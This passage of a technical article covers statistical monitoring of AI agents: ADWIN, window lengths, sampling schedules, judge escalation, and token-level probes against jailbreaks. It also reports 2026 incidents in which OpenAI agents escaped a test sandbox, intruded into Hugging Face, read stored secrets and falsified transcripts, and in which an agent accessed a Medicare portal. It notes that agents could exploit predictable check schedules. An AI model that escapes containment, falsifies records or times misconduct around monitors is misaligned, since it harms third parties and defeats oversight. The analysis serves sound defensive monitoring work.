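| 100 calls | 3.0 points | 0.7 | 6.7 |

The best window for the brief fault is as long as the fault. For the lasting fault, longer windows are eventually better, but they take time to fill. Twenty calls after the onset, a 20-call window contains only faulty calls, and its average has risen by 3.0 standard deviations. A 100-call window still contains 80 healthy calls, so its average has risen by only 1.3.

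No single length is best for both faults, and a designer rarely knows in advance how long a fault will last.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a detector that chooses the length from the data, so that nobody has to guess how quickly changes will happen. It is called ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, and works as follows:

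1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values, and compare their averages. Do this for every possible split.
3. If the averages differ by more than a threshold ε at any split, report a change, drop the oldest value and test the shorter window again.
4. When no split exceeds its threshold, keep the remaining values and wait for the next one.

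*Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* describes this loop and how the program saves memory by grouping old values into buckets of increasing size and storing only each bucket's sum and variance.

For values between 0 and 1, the threshold is

ε = √( ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to be from its expected value, whatever their distribution. The length n₀ + n₁ appears in the logarithm because testing many splits gives many chances for a false alarm. The designer chooses δ, which limits the chance of a false cut at each step. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of drift detectors, gives the test with 2ε in place of ε, so it is worth checking which version a program uses.

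ADWIN doesn't require healthy and faulty distributions to be specified in advance, but this makes it slow. In the 400-step example with δ = 0.05, the best split at step 400 has 200 calls on each side. Detecting a change at that split requires a difference of 23 percentage points, but the failure rate has risen by only 20. If failures are evenly spaced, ADWIN doesn't detect the change before the run ends. If the rate rose to 50%, ADWIN would detect the change about 37 steps after onset. A CUSUM with the weights from the example and a threshold of 8.96 would take about 21 steps.

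Bifet and Gavaldà also give a version of the threshold that uses the variance of the values. In the experiments for *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Ali Şenol found that his implementation of ADWIN had never raised an alarm because it left out the variance term. Correcting the error did not change his conclusions, but a detector that fails to raise alarms can make a faulty system look healthy. Running a detector on data with a known change would reveal this kind of error.

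*Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that some observations from before a change may stay in the window after a cut, although the error they cause shrinks as more steps follow the change. ADWIN also reacts to changes in either direction, so it may report a change when an agent starts making fewer errors.

### The smallest change a window can detect

Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a monitor can reliably detect with a window of fixed length. The monitor averages the last W outcomes from each of m runs, or n = mW outcomes in total, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Accuracy is q₀ before the change and q₁ after it. If the outcomes are independent, the average has a standard deviation of σ₀/√n before the change and σ₁/√n after it, where σᵢ² = qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

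Let α be the permitted chance of a false alarm at one look, and β the required chance of detection. Write z_x for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x. To keep false alarms at α, the monitor must raise an alarm only when the average falls below

k = q₀ − z_(1−α) σ₀/√n

To detect the drop with probability β, the new accuracy has to be far enough below this threshold:

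k − q₁ ≥ z_β σ₁/√n

Substituting k gives the smallest detectable drop:

q₀ − q₁ ≥ (z_(1−α) σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW)

In the 400-step example, the share of successful calls falls from 90% to 70%, so σ₀ is 0.30 and σ₁ is 0.46. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842. With a single run, the formula becomes 0.20 ≥ 0.879/√W, so W must be at least 19.3.

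A window of about 20 calls is therefore enough for a single check. The formula uses a normal approximation, but the exact figures are close. An alarm triggered by five or more failures in 20 calls has a 4.3% chance of being raised when nothing has changed and a 76% chance of detecting the increase. Smaller changes need much longer windows because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the window length. If the failure rate rose only to 20%, the window would need 69 calls.

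### Looking more than once

A single check is useful only if the operator knows when to run it, so in practice the monitor checks throughout the run. The table shows the results for a healthy 400-step run with a window of 20 calls. The sliding-window figures come from a standard approximation for the highest count in any window.

| Failures needed for an alarm | Chance that 20 faulty calls reach it | Healthy runs with a false alarm, 20 separate blocks | Healthy runs with a false alarm, sliding by one step |
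|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 59% | 89% |
| 6 | 58% | 20% | 51% |
| 7 | 39% | 4.7% | 18% |
| 8 | 23% | 0.8% | 4% |

The rule that seemed good for a single check raises a false alarm in 59% of healthy runs when the monitor applies it to every block. Requiring seven failures for an alarm lowers that share to below 5%, but then only 39% of blocks after the onset trigger one. A sliding window needs a limit of eight failures.

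The monitor also has more than one chance to detect a faulty agent. With blocks and a limit of seven, it needs 2.6 blocks on average, or 51 steps if the fault begins at the start of a block. By a rough calculation, the sliding window with a limit of eight needs a little over 40 steps. The CUSUM needed 38 at a similar ARL. Windows of a suitable length are therefore not much worse than a CUSUM here, if the designer sets the limit for the whole run.

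A simple way to set that limit is to divide the permitted false-alarm risk by the number of looks. This is safe but stricter than necessary when windows overlap, because neighbouring windows contain almost the same calls and their false alarms tend to come together. With a limit of eight failures, adding up the risk of all 381 looks gives an upper bound of 16%, but the actual risk is about 4%. A simulation or a large set of healthy runs gives a more accurate limit.

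### Pooling several runs

By the same formula, pooling outcomes from other runs reduces the noise as much as collecting the same number of additional outcomes from one run, and the pooled outcomes are available immediately. In the example, if six agents had the same fault, four calls from each would be enough for one look, instead of 20 from a single agent.

Şenol compared the formula with simulations of the detectors he used. Simulated accuracy started at 80% and dropped at turn 34 or 51 of a 100-turn dialogue. He set the thresholds on 12 healthy streams, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 5%, and looked for the size of drop that the detectors caught within 33 turns at least 80% of the time.

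| Dialogues pooled | Formula, one look | Formula, 67 looks | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points | about 50 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points | 10 points |

A single dialogue was therefore enough only if accuracy fell from 80% to about 30%. The simulation gave similar results with other window lengths. The scheduled changes in Şenol's actual dialogues were drops of 10 to 30 points, too small for these detectors to catch reliably in one dialogue.

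Pooling has several costs:

- The alarm does not identify the failing run. An operator learns that something has changed in the group but still has to find out where.
- The runs have to change at about the same time. Simulated dialogues can all change at turn 34, but real agents start at different times and reach difficult work at different steps. Lining them up by clock time suits a faulty shared tool, whereas lining them up by step suits a problem that develops as runs get longer.
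- Healthy runs dilute a fault in a single run. If only one of six pooled dialogues has changed, its accuracy has to fall by about 60 points for one look to detect it, compared with 24 if the monitor watched it alone.

An operator who expects both shared and individual faults could run a pooled monitor alongside the individual monitors and divide the allowed false alarms between them.

### Correlated steps

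The formula assumes independent outcomes, but retried calls make failures cluster. If neighbouring outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, and this correlation fades geometrically with distance, the variance of a long average is larger by a factor of

(1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 1.86

A window of 20 calls then contains about as much information as 11 independent calls, so the example needs 36 calls rather than 20 for one look. Keeping the limit of five failures in 20 would raise the false-alarm risk at each look from 4% to roughly 10%.

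One remedy is to count a series of retries of the same call as a single outcome. This discards the number of retries, which can serve as a separate signal because an agent that retries a hopeless call 15 times may be in trouble.

### Missing values

Some signals are not available at every step. A judge model may return an answer that the program can't read, or a step may contain no tool call. Şenol's window consists of the last W values that the monitor observed, so a missing value doesn't push an old one out.

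If the window skips missing values and always holds the same number of observations, the same threshold still applies, but the window covers more steps. For example, if a quarter of the values are missing, 20 observations cover about 27 steps. If the signal disappears altogether, the average stays at its last value, and a monitor may keep showing the agent as healthy for as long as the gap lasts.

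The window can instead cover the last 20 steps and average however many values they contain. Old data then drop out after 20 steps, but the average is noisier when values are missing, so the threshold should depend on how many are missing. Filling the gaps with zeros would be worse because the zeros would count as evidence about the agent. If failing agents produce more missing values than healthy ones, it makes sense to monitor the gaps as a separate signal.

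### The start of a run

A monitor that waits for a full window of 20 steps cannot raise an alarm during the first 19. Şenol's monitor filled a window of 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first scheduled change in his dialogues came at turn 34.

He later tested a CUSUM that used individual values instead of window averages and compared them with the first 30 turns. In simulated dialogues with a change at turn 31, it raised an alarm by turn 33 in 45% of cases if the signal shifted by 0.3, and in nearly all cases if it shifted by 0.5. The original monitor detected none of these changes by turn 33. The CUSUM needed 30 healthy turns as a baseline, so it could not help with a problem that began earlier.

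Waiting for the window to fill matters most in short runs. A ten-step run never fills a 20-step window, so the monitor would never raise an alarm, whether or not the run was failing. The monitor can avoid this delay by using a partly filled window, with a stricter threshold while it contains few observations, or by filling the window with values from earlier healthy runs. Those old values dilute the first faulty steps, and they can make the monitor less accurate if the new task has a different normal error rate.

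### Windows over tokens

AI companies already run classifiers over short windows to detect misuse of their models. These classifiers flag dangerous requests or answers rather than failing agents, but using them involves the same problem of combining many noisy scores.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop users from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe uses the model's activations to score each token for harmfulness. During training, the system takes a plain average of the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so one unusually high score does not mark the whole exchange as harmful. In use, it takes an exponentially weighted average instead, which requires storing one number rather than the last 16 scores.

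The training labels apply to whole exchanges and do not mark where the harmful part begins. A harmful exchange may open with many harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to give them high scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each window in proportion to exp(z/T), where z is its average score and T is a constant. Windows with low scores hardly count, so the probe can give the harmless opening a low score. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily, which suits the system because a single flag can end the response.

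The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get around the safeguards, using a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Among the window lengths they tried, about 16 tokens was best, and much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through. They counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, so the test doesn't measure how many harmful tokens came before the alarm.

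The probe is the first stage of the system. When its score is high, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Fewer than one in a hundred exchanges that reached the second stage therefore led to a refusal. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at this stage only uses some computing time.

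*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, shows how much the choice of window matters for long inputs. The researchers trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts for most of the probes. They then tested the probes on prompts in which code surrounded the request. The harmless long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

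| How the probe combines the token scores | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest exponentially weighted average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe of the same type, highest single-token scores | 1.73% | 1.85% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

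Averaging over the whole prompt misses nearly all the attacks, because a 50-token request makes up less than 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt.

The exponentially weighted average finds the attacks but flags many long harmless prompts. It gives half the weight to the newest token, which makes it about as noisy as a three-token window. The probe uses the average's highest value in the prompt, so a long prompt has far more chances to produce a high value by accident. The same probe flagged only 1.01% of short harmless prompts. The larger number of checks could explain this difference, although the long prompts also had different content.

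Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with the ten-token window for further experiments. An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token, so it can focus on the informative ones in the window. The window may not explain the good result, because the same type of probe missed fewer attacks and flagged only slightly more harmless prompts when single-token scores were used instead. Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The researchers warn that many of their results have large error bars. They studied only user prompts and did not test whether a probe could stop a response or an agent's run partway through.

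Smoothing also helps when a probe monitors a model's reasoning. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict from this reasoning whether the model's final answer would be harmful. The score from a probe that read one token at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, the average AUROC was 72.0% for probes that used only the last token, 91.3% for those that averaged over all tokens and 92.5% for those that kept the highest activations seen so far.

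These all-token methods are less suitable for very long runs. In an average over all tokens so far, the thousandth token has a weight of only 0.1%, so the average reacts less and less to new events. Keeping the highest activations avoids this dilution, but an early spike stays in the record even if the model later corrects itself. A limited window avoids both problems but gives noisier results.

Windows of 10 or 16 tokens are also much shorter than an agent's steps, which had a median length of 214 tokens in Zhu and colleagues' data. A token window can find one suspicious passage within a step, but detecting a gradual rise in tool errors requires a separate window over steps.

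### Window-limited CUSUM

A window can also supply the distribution of the signal after the onset, which a CUSUM needs and the designer usually doesn't know. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, estimate it from the last w observations:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1)) + ln( p(Z_t; θ_(t−1)) / p₀(Z_t) )

Here p₀ is the healthy distribution, and θ_(t−1) is the estimate from the w observations before the current one. In the 400-step example, θ is the failure rate, so the weight the detector gives each call depends on how often recent calls failed. If three of the last ten calls failed, the estimate is 30%, and another failure adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to the total, as before. If five of the last ten failed, the estimate is 50%, and another failure adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61.

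The estimated failure rate needs a lower limit, because if none of the last ten calls failed, the estimate would be zero and the next failure would subtract an infinite amount. The theory also requires the range of possible faulty distributions to exclude the healthy one. The designer might therefore restrict θ to failure rates of at least 15%.

The window only supplies the estimate, while the evidence accumulates in S_t, so the window can be much shorter than the detection delay. Xie and colleagues prove that, for large ARLs, the expected delay approaches ln(ARL)/D, the same leading term as for a CUSUM given the faulty distribution. This requires w to grow with the ARL, but more slowly than ln(ARL). The older window-limited generalized likelihood ratio test searches the window for the most likely onset and recalculates the evidence for each possible onset. Its window has to be at least as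 long as the detection delay, which makes the test much slower to compute.

With an ARL of 7,800, ln(ARL)/D is 58 steps in the example. We can roughly estimate how long the window of a window-limited CUSUM should be by considering two costs:

- After the onset, the window needs up to w steps to fill with faulty observations.
- Even a full window gives an imprecise estimate, which loses about 1/(2w) nats of evidence per step when there is one unknown quantity. With w = 5 this is 0.10 of the available 0.154 nats. With w = 20 it is 0.025.

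If the whole time taken to fill the window counts as lost, the delay is about w + 8.96/(0.154 − 1/(2w)) steps. It is shortest, at 89 steps, when the window is about 17 steps long. This estimate is pessimistic because a partly filled window provides some evidence, but it suggests that not knowing the faulty rate can add considerable delay at realistic ARLs. The result that the extra delay becomes negligible holds only when the ARL is extremely large.

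The detector can't raise an alarm during the first w steps. Neighbouring estimates also share many observations, so the amounts the detector adds to the total are no longer independent, even if the agent's steps are. This makes the false-alarm rate harder to calculate.

In *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem by waiting for later observations. Their method detects when robots start to move together in a new way. It scores each observation with an estimate from the w observations that follow it, so the estimate doesn't depend on the observation being scored, but every score arrives w steps late. The researchers derive a formula for the window length that minimises the approximate detection delay, but the best length depends on the strength of the change, which the designer has to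 guess.

Xie and colleagues propose running several detectors with different window lengths in parallel. In theory, this performs as well as the best single window, and the designer doesn't have to choose that window in advance. Each detector needs little computing time, since it updates one total per step. However, the designer has to set the thresholds for the whole group.

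## How often to look, and how fast anyone responds

The windows described so far contain every step. At the speeds Dubey measured, a monitor that reads only the logs needs about a third of a second of computing for a 400-step run. Judge models and human reviewers cost far more per check, so the operator has to choose which steps they read.

### Choosing which steps to read

There are five common arrangements:

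- *Watching every step* gives the most evidence and costs the most.
- *Fixed-interval sampling* reads every k-th step, such as every twentieth.
- *Random sampling* reads each step with some probability q, whatever happened at the other steps.
- *Tightening sampling* reads few steps until one looks suspicious, and then reads more of them.
- *Review after the run* reads the finished record. It can use everything that happened, but it can't prevent any of it.

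Under random sampling, a fault that lasts L steps goes unseen only if the monitor skips all L of them, which has probability (1 − q)^L. The chance of reading at least one faulty step is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^L

The table compares this with a fixed interval that uses the same resources, assuming the fault is equally likely to start at any point in the interval.

| Length of the fault | Random, q = 0.05 | Every twentieth step |
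|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5% | 5% |
| 10 steps | 40% | 50% |
| 20 steps | 64% | 100% |
| 60 steps | 95% | 100% |

To see 95% of ten-step faults, a random sample would have to include 26% of all steps.

The fixed interval does better here because it never leaves a long gap by accident, but it does worse when the agent's work follows a regular cycle. If an agent runs its tests every twenty steps, the monitor might read only test runs. An agent that worked out the schedule could also misbehave between checks. Reading one randomly chosen step from each block of twenty is a reasonable compromise. The monitor then reads at least one step from 48% of ten-step faults and from every fault of 39 steps or more, and the agent can't easily predict which step will be read.

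A judge model can read a faulty step and still miss the fault. The one Dubey measured caught 54.8% of failures. If it read 5% of the steps and its mistakes were independent, the effective q would fall from 0.05 to 0.027, and the chance of catching a ten-step fault would be 24% instead of 40%. Its mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. A judge that can't recognise a kind of fault would catch few more of them by reading more steps. The judge also wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy cases. At that rate, with 20 checks in a 400-step run, about two-thirds of healthy runs would get at least one false flag.

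### What sampling does to the delay

A monitor that accumulates evidence needs many readings, so skipping steps slows it down almost in proportion. Suppose that in the 400-step example, checking whether a call really failed takes a lot of resources, so the monitor reads only one step in five. A run then has 80 readings, and keeping false alarms to 5% of healthy runs requires an average run length (ARL) of about 1,560 readings. Each reading provides 0.154 nats of evidence, so detection takes about ln(1,560)/0.154 = 48 readings after the onset, or 239 steps, but only 200 steps remain in the run.

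This quotient overstates the delay when the ARL is this short, as it did when the monitor read every step. Interpolating between the CUSUM delays calculated earlier gives about 28 readings, or 140 steps. The average alarm would come before the end of the run, but by a rough calculation, one failing run in five would finish before the alarm.

Sampling more often once the CUSUM total rises above zero removes most of the delay that sparse sampling adds. In the third row of the next table, the monitor reads every fifth step while the total is zero and every step while it is above zero. All the delays in the table are for monitors that raise a false alarm in 5% of healthy runs, and all except the first and last are approximate.

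| Scheme | Share of steps read in a healthy run | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 100% | 38 steps |
| Every third step | 33% | 90 steps |
| Every fifth step, then every step after a failed call | 31% | 50 steps |
| Every fifth step | 20% | 140 steps |
| Review after the run | 100% | at least 200 steps |

The tightening scheme requires about as much reading as checking every third step and detects problems nearly twice as fast. If the skipped steps are still in the log, the monitor can go back and read them once a reading looks suspicious. But tightening only helps after that first suspicious reading, so if a single harmful action leaves no trace in the steps around it, the monitor reads that action in only one case out of five.

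### A cheap monitor and a costly judge

*Escalation* applies the same idea with two different models. A low-compute monitor scores every step and calls a more compute-intensive judge only when the score is high. The judge then confirms or dismisses the alarm.

How well escalation works depends heavily on the judge. Dubey first simulated it with an assumed judge that caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 2% of healthy cases. Escalation caught about 82% as many failures as judging every step, with 8% of the judge calls. Dubey then reran the simulation with the rates measured for a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Escalation used about 6% of the calls but caught only 43% as many failures as judging every step, with a range of 39% to 47% across five repetitions.

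That drop is slightly larger than the judge's lower accuracy alone would suggest, since scaling 82% by 54.8/90 gives 50%. Both percentages come from simulated signals, so neither can be used to predict what an operator would see. The correction is still informative because only the judge changed. Anyone planning an escalation system should measure the judge on their own agent's failures before relying on it.

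In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, the monitor raised 538 alarms, of which 40 were true. If the measured judge's mistakes were independent of the monitor's, it would confirm 22 of the true alarms and 26 of the false ones. The share of alarms that are true would rise from 7.4% to 46%, but the operator would miss 18 failures that the monitor had caught. The assumed judge would have confirmed 36 true alarms and 10 false ones.

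It is again doubtful that the monitor and the judge are independent. On the runs that Dubey used to measure the judge, the monitor caught every case of corrupted context, while the judge caught 18%. If the judge can dismiss alarms, it will dismiss most of the correct alarms about corrupted context. The judge was reliable when the agent had wandered from its goal, but under escalation it receives those cases only if the monitor flags them first.

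An operator can reduce both losses by accepting some alarms without the judge's agreement, and by sending the judge a small random sample of the steps the monitor did not flag. The sample also lets the operator estimate how much the monitor misses, which can't be estimated from the alarms alone.

### From onset to containment

The detection delay ends with the alarm, but the damage may not. The total latency is a sum of five parts:

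total = evidence gathering + computation + queueing + human review + containment

Evidence gathering is the detection delay discussed so far, about 18 minutes for the CUSUM in the example at 28 seconds per step. Computation takes negligible time for a log monitor and seconds or more for a judge model. Queueing is the time an alarm waits for a free reviewer. Human review is the time the reviewer takes to decide, and containment is the time needed to stop the agent, withdraw its permissions and undo its actions where possible.

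Queueing links the false-alarm rate to the speed of response. If alarms arrive at random at a rate of a per hour, and one reviewer can handle b per hour with varying review times, a standard result for the average wait in hours is

a / (b(b − a))

A more sensitive monitor can lead to a slower response. Suppose 100 healthy 400-step runs finish every hour and a review takes 10 minutes on average, so b is 6. If 5% of runs raise false alarms, 5 alarms arrive per hour and each waits 50 minutes on average. If 1% do, 1 alarm arrives per hour and the average wait is 2 minutes. The stricter threshold adds 11 steps, or about 5 minutes, to the detection delay, but the reviewer still reaches the alarm 43 minutes sooner overall.

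The other remedy is to pause the agent as soon as the alarm is raised, so that it is idle during the wait instead of doing damage. In the example, a false alarm would delay a run by an hour on average, including the review. This happens in 5% of healthy runs, so the average delay is 3 minutes per healthy run, compared with about three hours for a 400-step run. Pausing is less attractive when the agent is operating something that can't be left alone, such as a half-finished database migration.

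Some responses need no person. Dubey returned 55 runs that had gone wrong to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts, then let them continue. When the program also gave the agent the name of the failed check, 45% of the runs recovered, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. Across all 120 runs, task success rose from 52% to 73%. The checks flagged no correct runs, so none were made worse, but a statistical monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would sometimes send back an agent that was working correctly.

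Automatic repair also failed when the tool itself was broken, because retrying returned the same broken result. In those cases it was better to stop the run. An automatic cut-off ended looping runs after 10 steps instead of the previous 30.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Companies publish little about their review times, but OpenAI has described its internal practice three times in 2026.

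The March account concerns the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor covers the company's standard internal deployments and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its completion. A language model reads both the tool calls and the agent's reasoning, and passes suspicious sessions to human reviewers. Because the review starts after the session ends, the detection delay includes the rest of the session. If an agent went wrong halfway through a three-hour run, its session could reach a human reviewer two hours later.

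OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company wanted something faster. During limited internal use, a model built to work for very long periods kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one case it spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment and then published its results on a public site, although it had been told to post them only internally. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people had already built on it.

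OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Alerts don't have to wait in a central team's queue, but the response depends on the user being present. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 1% of the waits for a user's next message lasted about 14 hours or more.

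To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. The company doesn't report counts, the false-alarm rate, coverage or review times. OpenAI also chose situations it already knew about, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of failure.

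OpenAI's August technical report, published after the intrusion described below, is more specific about time. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor flags concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring of the models' reasoning had previously focused on internal coding, not on research work such as training and evaluation. OpenAI now aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools.

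These are targets, and the report gives no measured response times. Only just meeting both would take an hour. In that hour, an agent that takes 28 seconds per step would complete about 130 steps, and one that takes 1.5 seconds would complete about 2,400. The rule does specify in advance what happens when reviewers are unsure, which matters because they often are when the evidence is weak.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

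In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's report gives these dates, in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service |
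| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage of the service; staff take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
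| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The detection delay depends on which event counts as the onset. The alert on 19 July came 8 days after the intrusion began, 11 days after the agents reached the internet for the second time and 54 days after they first reached it. The alert was about separate activity inside OpenAI, and investigators found the connection to Hugging Face only while following up on it. By then Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion on its own.

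The alert of 27 June came a day after the agents had taken over the internal service and two weeks before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on warning signs, and OpenAI says some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Reading more steps would not have helped at that point, because the tool had already gathered enough evidence and computed its result. The delay arose in human review, where staff investigated but those on call saw no need to stop the test.

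That judgment looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff had received and rightly dismissed, so readers can't tell whether a rule that stopped the test on 27 June would also have stopped a lot of harmless work. OpenAI also claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the intrusion, but this claim covers only detection, and OpenAI doesn't give the monitor's false-alarm rate.

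Staff began to stop the test 5 hours and 34 minutes after the last alert. The delay gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself. Under the new targets, staff would have had to pause the test by about 13:00 unless they had shown that the alarm was false. Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down the family of research models involved, then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

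Independent evidence exists for only part of this chronology. It comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted by two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They dated the agents' main message exchange to the evening of 8 July, with a peak on 11 July during the attack. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why they ended. OpenAI's detection and response were outside the investigation's scope, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so OpenAI is the only source for the alert times.

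METR's team had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review after the runs. It spent six days on site, used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, partly on experiments, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable. It found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. A monitor that read a falsified record could be misled even if it checked every step.

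### The Medicare portal

A month before the Hugging Face intrusion, another OpenAI agent gained access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. In this case most of the recorded time passed without anyone at the portal's operator, Services Australia, knowing that something had happened:

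| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's discovery | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 55 days |
| From discovery to an email to the agency | to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the email to someone reading it | to 11 September | 1 day |
| From reading to public announcement | to 23 September | 12 days |

The discovery and reading dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* confirms that OpenAI learned of the access during a review in August. It adds that the email went to a public inbox, which often received hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. The agency told the national cyber security centre five days after the email arrived.

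A better runtime monitor could have shortened only the first interval. The remaining 42 days or more depended on whom OpenAI told and when. The agency's own systems did not raise an alarm either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

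It is unclear from the dates whether a monitor missed the agent's behaviour in June or no monitor was reading the run. The second is plausible because the run was an evaluation, and OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitors had focused on coding rather than research. If so, q was zero for the whole run, and a lower threshold or a longer window would not have helped.

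## Baselines: what counts as normal

If the 10% failure rate of the healthy agent in the 400-step example is a poor estimate, every threshold that depends on it will be off. A monitor's *baseline* is the record of healthy behaviour against which it compares new observations. There are four common kinds:

- A *frozen baseline* comes from healthy runs before deployment and doesn't change afterwards.
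- An *early-run baseline* comes from the first part of the current run, such as its first 50 steps.
- A *rolling baseline* covers a fixed number of recent steps and moves forward with the run.
- A *written rule* states what the agent may do, such as which tools it may call. It requires no data from healthy runs.

### How each kind goes wrong

A frozen baseline causes false alarms when behaviour changes for a good reason. In *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five language-model agents that answered questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep updating what they knew. The researchers summarised the group's behaviour as one number per step and took its normal range from steps 100 to 300. The number later drifted out of that range and caused repeated alarms,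 although the agents were only learning. With a rolling baseline of 200 steps, the number stayed mostly within the limits.

A baseline taken from the start of a run automatically fits the current model, prompt and task, but it also includes any fault already present. If 30% of calls fail from the first step, a 30% failure rate counts as normal. Runs that get worse before a baseline exists need some other check.

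A short baseline can also mislead by chance. The agent's true failure rate is 10%, but in about 11% of healthy runs at most two of the first 50 calls fail, which gives an estimated normal rate of 4% or less. Suppose a CUSUM is then set to detect a rise from 4% to 12%. At the true rate, its total rises by about 0.03 nats per step and reaches the usual threshold of 8.96 within about 280 steps, so the monitor would probably raise a false alarm before the run ends at step 400.

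Written rules can't detect a harmful pattern made up of permitted actions. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, simulated an agent whose use of safe tools fell from 75% of its calls to 15%. The agent broke no rules in any of the 900 steps across this and two other scenarios. The design guaranteed that result, because the forbidden tools were not among the six the agent could use, and its delegation chains grew to at most five levels, below the limit of ten.

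### A decline too slow for a rolling baseline

A rolling baseline absorbs slow changes. Suppose an agent's failure rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point every 100 calls. One monitor compares the failure rate over the latest 50 calls with the rate over the 200 calls before them, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds three standard deviations. A second monitor uses a frozen baseline of 10% and raises an alarm when the failure rate over the latest 50 calls exceeds 22.7%, which is three standard deviations above the baseline. The table shows the average values, counting calls from the start of the rise.

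| Calls since the rise began | Latest 50 calls | Rolling baseline | Rolling monitor's alarm limit | Frozen monitor's alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
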